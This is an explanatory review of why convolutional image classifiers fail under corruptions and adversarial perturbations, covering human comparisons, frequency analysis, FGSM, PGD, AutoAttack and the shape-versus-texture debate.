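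An obvious remedy is to train CNNs on distorted images. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps and compared the networks with people on similar images. The human participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. A noise pattern followed each image to limit further processing in the brain, because a CNN makes only a single pass through its layers. The experiments covered twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials.

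Three CNNs trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people at classifying greyscale pictures. People did slightly better on low-contrast pictures and much better on noisy, blurred or rotated ones. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled nearly every picture a bottle, while people's answers stayed spread over the categories.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s from scratch on distorted images. Each network beat the human observers on the distortion it had trained on, so the architecture could handle these distortions. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at about chance level (6.25%) on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The reverse was also true. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person, although the researchers compared human performance on them only informally.

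Adding more distortions to the training data didn't make networks robust to distortions they hadn't seen. One network trained on eight distortions at once did well on all of them, but networks trained this way reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on a type of noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Later work showed that the failure depends partly on how the network is trained. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on clean images, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Its accuracy on the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions that aren't noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. They point out that the 2018 experiments used much stronger noise. Those networks were also trained from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet, so noise strength may not fully explain the different results. Some transfer between corruptions is possible,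 but a gain of about 5 points is small compared with the 34 points the original network lost on these twelve corruptions.

### Coarse and fine detail

Training on noisy images can also make a network worse at handling other corruptions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this using spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of various widths, directions and strengths. Wide stripes, the low frequencies, carry coarse structure such as a bright sky above dark ground. Stripes a pixel or two wide, the high frequencies, carry fine detail such as fur.

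For an image X and its damaged version C(X), the damage is the difference C(X) − X. Yin and colleagues measured how much of it is high-frequency:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where H is a filter that removes the lowest frequencies. Natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to a natural image it is concentrated in the fine detail. Many kinds of blur also change mainly fine detail, by removing it. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. With contrast this is easy to see, because lowering the contrast subtracts a faint copy of the picture from itself, and that copy has the same mix of frequencies as the picture.

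This suggests why training on noisy images makes networks less robust to fog and contrast changes. Noise hides fine detail first, because the image signal is weakest there. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse structure, which these changes alter.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary WRN-28-10 made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The same architecture trained with Gaussian noise made far fewer errors at high frequencies and slightly more at the lowest ones. When they added random noise only in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the noise-trained one.

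They also trained networks with a filter in front that removed either high or low frequencies. Here are some of the ResNet-50 accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
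| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 25 points on Gaussian noise but lowered it by about 10 on fog and 9 on contrast. Removing high frequencies also helped with noise and hurt with fog and contrast, while removing low frequencies did the opposite. These filtering results are good evidence that frequency explains the trade-off, because filtering directly controls which frequencies the network can use. JPEG compression fits this explanation less well, since noise training helped with it but removing high frequencies lowered accuracy by 9 points.

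The ordinary network's 44.9% on Gaussian noise is much higher than the 29% implied by Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures for the same architecture. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, whereas the published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noisy images in those files also contain compression damage. Other differences may contribute to the gap, but results from the two versions shouldn't go into the same ranking.

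Training a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog can make it less accurate on foggy images. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", which had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that low frequencies are harder for a network to learn to ignore because they carry so much of a natural image. The frequency of a corruption therefore helps predict which existing methods will fail on it, but it isn't a reliable guide to choosing better training data. Yin and colleagues had more success with a varied mixture of image transformations, which improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

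People seem to recognise objects using a narrower range of spatial frequencies than CNNs do. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports that humans use a band one octave wide, whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. The band for neural networks was two to four times wider, so noise at frequencies that people can ignore still caused errors. It is unclear whether a narrower band would make a network more robust, since adversarial training widened the band further while making networks more robust to adversarial perturbations.

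### When corrupted images are already in the training data

The human advantage shrank within a few years. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the laboratory comparison with 90 observers, 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. Standard CNNs trained on ImageNet still did worse than people. CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images approached or exceeded human accuracy, and the size of the training set had a larger effect than the architecture. The observers again saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so people with more time might have done better.

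In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied 14 corruptions continuously, from an untouched image to one with nothing left to recognise. They found a larger robustness gap between people and networks than earlier benchmarks had shown. Benchmarks that test only a few fixed severities can miss the range in which people still recognise images but networks don't.

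As with ImageNet-R, part of the improvement may come from training sets that already contain such images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests generalisation for models trained on huge web collections. They searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found images like those in ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital groups. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which is how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a trained network. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and their own new benchmark.

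For a CNN trained only on clean ImageNet images, ImageNet-C still measures robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, as intended, and researchers still use it. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests classifiers on it and two successors, one with ten new corruptions and one with twelve that take the three-dimensional scene into account. For a network trained on web images, a good ImageNet-C score still shows that it handles fog and noise well, which is what most users care about, but is weak evidence of how it will perform on corruptions that weren't in its training data.

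LAION-C tries to measure that with six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
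- **Stickers** covers it with between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes the cells of a grid alternately lighter and darker.

Each distortion has five intensities, and the task is again to choose among 16 broad categories. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who together completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. The people had 2.5 seconds per picture, over ten times as long as in the earlier studies, and could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

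Some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| | Overall | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 42.3 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 43.8 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 54.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 54.8 | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 20.8 | 77.4 |
| EVA-G (vision transformer) | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
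| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |

ConvNeXt-XXL, the strongest CNN in the table, nearly matches the best person overall and beats the average person on everything except stickers. The best transformer is 12 points ahead of the best person, mostly because of its scores on shapes, stickers and checkerboards. The best person is still slightly ahead of these models on mosaics and glitches. The 35-point difference between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-XXL can't be attributed to architecture alone, because ConvNeXt-XXL is also far larger and was trained on about two billion web images.

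LAION-C is difficult partly because its distortions destroy so much of the image. To check that enough remained to recognise, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on the distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Models therefore score low on these two distortions more because they haven't learned to handle them than because the images lack information.

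Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. Both the 2021 study and LAION-C measure error consistency,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of images on which a person and a network are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images by chance alone, so agreement at that level gives κ = 0. If they always failed on the same images, κ would be 1. On LAION-C, the values between models and people stayed below about 0.45, roughly as in 2021, although accuracy had improved a great deal.

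The stickers suggest one reason. At the highest intensity they hide about 92% of the object, yet some transformers still choose the right category, probably by using the background that remains visible. The background helps when boats are on water and birds are in trees, but it would help much less with ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in random rooms.

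## How can a change too small to see alter the answer?

A CNN's class scores depend on every pixel value. If each value moves by one or two brightness steps in the most harmful direction, the effects can add up until a wrong class has the highest score, even though a person sees no difference.

### The discovery in 2013

Two groups found the weakness independently in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a wrong label l of their choice. They searched for the r that minimises

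c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network moves towards label l. The constant c sets the balance between the two, and the researchers varied it until they had a small change that worked.

The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. In one set of photographs, AlexNet labelled all the originals correctly and all the altered versions "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two brightness steps.

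Random noise did far less harm than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but left accuracy at 51%. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on separate halves of MNIST, computed perturbations for one network and scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1. The network trained on the other half then got 43% of the digits wrong, against 2.7% under random noise of the same size. So the weakness isn't specific to one training run, and an attacker who can't see a network's weights can compute perturbations on a substitute network.

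Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied the problem in computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017. They tested a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. By following the gradient of the detector's score, the researchers got past a linear classifier almost every time with 5 to 10 added keywords.

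### Following the gradient

Training calculates how the loss depends on each weight. The same calculation can show how the loss depends on each pixel value, and an attacker can then change the pixels instead of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss L for the correct label y.
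2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every input value, leaving the weights alone.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by the budget ε and add the result to the image.

In one line,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Nearly every value therefore changes by the full ε. In a test on CIFAR-10, ε was 0.1 and the pixel values had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. A convolutional network misclassified 87% of the resulting images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

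FGSM takes one large step in a direction that is only correct at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and recalculates the direction each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

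where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 steps and α is 2. A random start might put the pixel at 103. Three upward moves would take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection pulls the last one back to 108.

Mądry and colleagues tried both attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on perturbed images to make it more robust. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These three results differ only because some attacks searched more effectively for perturbations that cause errors.

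They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear score, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the same kind of sum as the edge filter's. If every input changes by ε in the direction that moves the score the wrong way, the score changes by ε Σ|wᵢ|.

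For the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, with weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 4/255, or about 0.0157, such an aligned change moves the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0157 ≈ 23.6

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0157 ≈ 0.06

The ratio between the two is √150,528, or about 388, compared with √6 for the six-weight edge filter. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points. An aligned change can erase that lead by altering each value by less than one brightness step, while random noise at the full budget would need about 80 times its typical effect. The chosen weight size affects the absolute numbers but not the ratio.

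For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Random changes mostly cancel out, which also explains why training on random noise helps so little. One of their MNIST networks got 89.4% of FGSM images wrong, and a network trained with random changes of ±ε still got 86.2% wrong.

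A deep CNN is nonlinear overall but has mostly linear parts. Its ReLUs are linear on either side of zero, so near any one image the whole network behaves like a single linear function whose weights are the gradient. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the predicted label stayed wrong over a wide range. This is evidence against an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might be scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals.

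The linear account is incomplete. If the loss were linear over the whole budget, PGD could not improve on FGSM, but it lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by another ten points. They also found harmful perturbations in many unrelated directions, some of them pointing partly against the gradient at the original image. The network is therefore noticeably nonlinear even within 8/255.

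The other gap is that the account takes the weights as given, so it explains how small changes accumulate but not why training produces a network that responds to patterns people can't see. A later hypothesis is that these patterns actually help predict the class. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, could in principle keep its output constant around every training image and still separate the classes. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce vulnerability on this scale, but the mathematics of deep networks doesn't make it unavoidable.

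### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error

If a network makes some errors under random noise, how close should the nearest error be? Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, answered this first for a linear classifier, whose errors fill the whole region on one side of a flat boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of n values moves an image a distance of about σ√n, but typically only about σ of that is towards the boundary. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ, the l2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

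d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise itself has a length of about 5.54. So a 1% error rate under noise that is plainly visible implies an error more than 20 times closer.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CNNs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246, which only roughly matches the one the attack found at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, there was an error at 0.024.

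This makes adversarial examples less mysterious but harder to remove. To keep its nearest error at an l2 distance of 0.5 from an image, a common budget on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier could mislabel only about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of that image at σ = 0.1. Networks make errors far more often. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified just 77.5% of test images correctly under the same noise.

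Part of the argument holds for every classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a theorem about how quickly a region grows when its boundary moves outwards. It implies that, if the error rate under Gaussian noise is μ and below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Flat boundaries reach this limit, so no other shape of boundary gives a larger median distance at the same error rate. The theorem covers only images that are already noisy, and for clean images the evidence linking the error rate under noise to the distance to the nearest error is experimental.

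Some adversarially trained networks are exceptions on clean images. A CIFAR-10 network had its errors somewhat farther away than the formula predicts, and an MNIST network resisted small perturbations without becoming better at handling noise. Robustness to noise and robustness to chosen perturbations usually increase together, but a network can gain one without the other.

### Networks with random weights

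Theorists have also asked whether networks are fragile before they learn anything. They study random networks, whose weights are independent random draws, as at the start of training. A simple example is a single linear score, Σ wᵢxᵢ, where x is an image with n values and the random weights w have total length 1. The score's size is typically about ‖x‖/√n, because most of the products cancel. Since the weights have length 1, this is also the distance from x to the boundary where the score changes sign. For an image with 150,528 values, this distance is about a quarter of one per cent of the image's length, ‖x‖.

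Between 2020 and 2023, several groups proved that random fully connected networks have adversarial examples at about this distance. The first proof required each layer to be narrower than the one before, but later proofs removed this restriction. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the results to convolutional networks. The simpler of its two theorems assumes odd activation functions, for which σ(−x) = −σ(x), so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output.

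The proof uses all the inputs that can be made by rotating the original input's channel values, with the same rotation at each position. Because the activation functions are odd, positive and negative outputs are equally common among these rotated inputs. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every rotated input is close to another whose output has the opposite sign. The random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so with high probability the original input has such a neighbour too.

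This theorem requires only that the first layer be convolutional with random weights, and allows any layers with odd activations after it. For ReLU, Daniely's other theorem requires random weights in every layer, a fixed number of layers, and enough channels relative to the size of the input. Neither proof gives a way to find the perturbation. The guaranteed distance is about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input channels rather than the number of pixel values. A colour photograph has only three channels, far too few for the bound to guarantee a small perturbation.

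Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reach the much smaller distance ‖x‖/√n, with n now the total number of input values, and prove that a single gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 0.95. Their argument has three parts. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in size, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Walking that far against the output therefore changes it by at least

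(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the sign flips. In other words, a random CNN is close enough to linear for the linear account to work.

This result requires more assumptions. The activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for it as well. The number of layers is fixed, the number of channels can't grow too much from one layer to the next, and even the input needs a number of channels at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. ResNet-50 fits these assumptions poorly, since it uses ReLU and goes from 3 channels to 64 in its first layer.

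*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on 200 untrained CNNs for each input size, at ten points per network. The median distance to the closest adversarial example changed with input size as predicted. However, "most" in the title of the 2026 paper means most random settings of the weights, and trained weights aren't random. The theorems give reason to expect networks to be fragile before training, but they don't rule out that training could make them less fragile.

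### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking every test image that the network classifies correctly and counting those on which the attack fails. If the attack searches poorly for a change that would alter the answer, the measured accuracy is too high, and many early defences hampered this search. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a new defence works against known attacks until stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it.

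The usual cause is gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations still exist nearby but the gradient doesn't help an attack find them. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) mentions that some defences do this by including a step that has no gradient, such as rounding pixel values, and others by adding random elements that make the estimated gradient wrong.

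Biggio and colleagues had already encountered masking in 2013. Neural networks that checked PDF files seemed far more robust than other classifiers because the networks' scores were almost flat around many malicious files, so the attack's search stopped after a few steps. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones gave the search a direction again.

Very confident predictions can also mask a network's gradient. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the softmax gives the correct class. With two classes, if the correct class leads by 5 points, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.007, and the gradient shrinks in proportion to it. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no label, but it raises the lead to 500 points, and the computer rounds the wrong class's probability to zero. The gradient then vanishes, so PGD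 has no direction to move in and the network looks robust.

Ford and colleagues suggested checking defences with Gaussian noise, which requires no gradient. A defence that really moves errors farther from the input should usually also reduce errors under this noise. They tested several failed ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random image resizing, and none reduced errors under it.

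### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning for each defence. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

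DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so high confidence alone doesn't make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

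FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. Square Attack, the fourth, makes random changes to the image without using gradients and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. It queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. In all but one case, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. Four CIFAR-10 networks show why a single attack isn't enough. They appear here under the surname of each paper's first author, with accuracies in per cent at a budget of about 8/255:

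| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks give similar results on Mądry's network, which has almost no gradient masking. On Atzmon's, the cross-entropy attack barely lowers accuracy, while the DLR version halves it. On Xiao's, FAB fails completely and the gradient-free attack is the most effective. Pang's network has the highest clean accuracy of the four but no robust accuracy.

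Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. In line with this, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each defence's AutoAttack result next to the best estimate known from any source, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Is accuracy under attack the right score?

Brau and colleagues have recently objected that testing against known attacks, however strong, gives no information about perturbations that nobody has tried, so a defence without a proof may still fail against a new attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, object that the score depends on a particular norm, budget and attack, which may not match what a deployed system encounters. The test also needs labelled images from the network's own task, which an outside auditor may not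 have. It is also slow. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on an H100 graphics processor to test one large network on 1,000 images.

As a complement, Wang and colleagues propose structural gradient alignment, which computes one gradient per image and measures how well its edges match those in the picture. Their hypothesis is that robust networks respond mostly to the visible structure of a scene. Ten unlabelled public photographs are enough to score a model. Across 38 models, including some that combine vision with language, the method ranked pairs of models in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

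That is accurate enough for a quick first screening, but the score still orders about one pair in six differently, and it doesn't measure how many images a network would classify correctly under attack. The comparison also uses attack-based rankings as its reference, so it can't show that the new score detects weaknesses the attacks miss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general theory linking edge alignment to robustness.

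## Which image features do CNNs rely on, and does that explain the failures?

CNNs trained in the usual way rely on small local patterns more than people do, and some of these patterns are invisible to people. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the failures based on this. CNNs may rely on texture instead of shape, on fragile patterns that do predict the class, or on backgrounds and other clues that stop working in a new setting. A network might rely on any of these but fail for another reason, so better evidence comes from changing what it relies on and measuring whether its robustness also changes.

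### A cat with an elephant's skin

A variant of ResNet-50 with a receptive field of only 9 × 9 pixels, which can contain fur but not a whole cat, ranked the correct class among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. This result does not fit early accounts of CNNs, which held that their layers combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

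Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether CNNs rely on shape or texture, using images in which the two belong to different classes. They made these images with style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people and four CNNs sorted 1,280 of these cue-conflict images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

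The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images chose the shape 81% of the time, so the architecture doesn't force a CNN to prefer texture.

Stylised training also helped with corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised images had an mCE of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, down from 76.7, without seeing any of the corruptions in training. Geirhos and colleagues credited the shape-based features, reasoning that noise or snow easily damages texture but leaves an object's shape fairly intact.

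Their own results only partly fit that account. Training on stylised images alone gave an mCE of 77.3, no better than ordinary training. The resulting network made fewer errors than the ordinarily trained one under noise, but far more under defocus blur and JPEG compression. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network's accuracy on clean images was only 60.2%, which also raises mCE.

### Does preferring shape make a network more robust?

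Stylised training makes texture useless, but it also makes the training images far more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects using edge maps, white-on-black outlines with no texture. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, first on altered images and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in their accuracy on corrupted images don't come from differences in clean accuracy.

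| Altered images used in training | Shape answers, out of 100 | Texture answers, out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

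Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered images. ResNet-50s showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on corrupted images was 58.0% after ordinary training, 52.2% after training on edge maps and 78.2% after training on stylised photographs. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles make the network more robust and that the preference for shape is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

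This is strong evidence that a preference for shape isn't enough to make a CNN robust to corruptions, but it doesn't show that relying on texture is harmless. Training on edge maps may have made the network depend on thin, sharp lines, which blur and noise also damage.

Mummadi and colleagues froze all the filters of a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers, using corrupted images. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur. The filters therefore already picked up patterns that survive these corruptions, but the network gave those patterns too little weight. The retraining needs examples of the corruption, so it isn't a practical defence against unknown ones.

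Researchers are still developing training methods based on the texture explanation. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two additions to the training loss that they expected to favour shape. The first penalises a network if its early layers respond differently to an image and a blurred copy. The second makes the network's internal representations of images from the same class more similar. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with the first and 69.1% with the second. The second also raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points, more than its 0.8-point gain on corrupted images. Ranabhat and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, so these small gains don't support the idea that shape bias improves robustness.

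### Removing one feature at a time

It is also disputed whether CNNs prefer texture in the first place. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the cue-conflict experiment:

1. The texture images also carried colour and pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used photographs of many copies side by side, so a "bottle texture" is full of small bottles.
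2. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the CNNs received much more evidence for the texture class.
3. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues put the texture only inside an object's outline, on a white background. The CNNs then preferred texture less strongly, as the second objection predicts. But in another, people still leaned towards shape when told to answer by texture, so the icons probably don't explain the whole human preference.

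Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list of names without icons.

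The share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept, in per cent:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, but the larger loss is partly due to a harsher treatment. By their own measures, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while the filter used to reduce texture left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling also adds false edges between tiles. Drawing the edges of an 8 × 8 grid on an otherwise intact image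 cut the standard network's accuracy to 54%, compared with 7% after a full shuffle.

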